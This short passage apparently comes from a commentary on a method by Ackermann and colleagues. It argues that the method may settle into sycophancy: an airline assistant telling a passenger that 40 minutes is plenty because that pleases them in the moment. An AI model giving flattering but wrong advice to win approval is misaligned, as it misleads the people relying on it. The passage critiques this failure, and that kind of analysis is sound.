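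Ackermann and colleagues don't show that the method avoids regions that are flat but wrong, and sycophancy may well be one. There are many ways to tell a passenger that 40 minutes is plenty, and nearly all would please the passenger at the time. The airline would do better to ask for the rating after the trip, when the passenger knows whether the advice was right.
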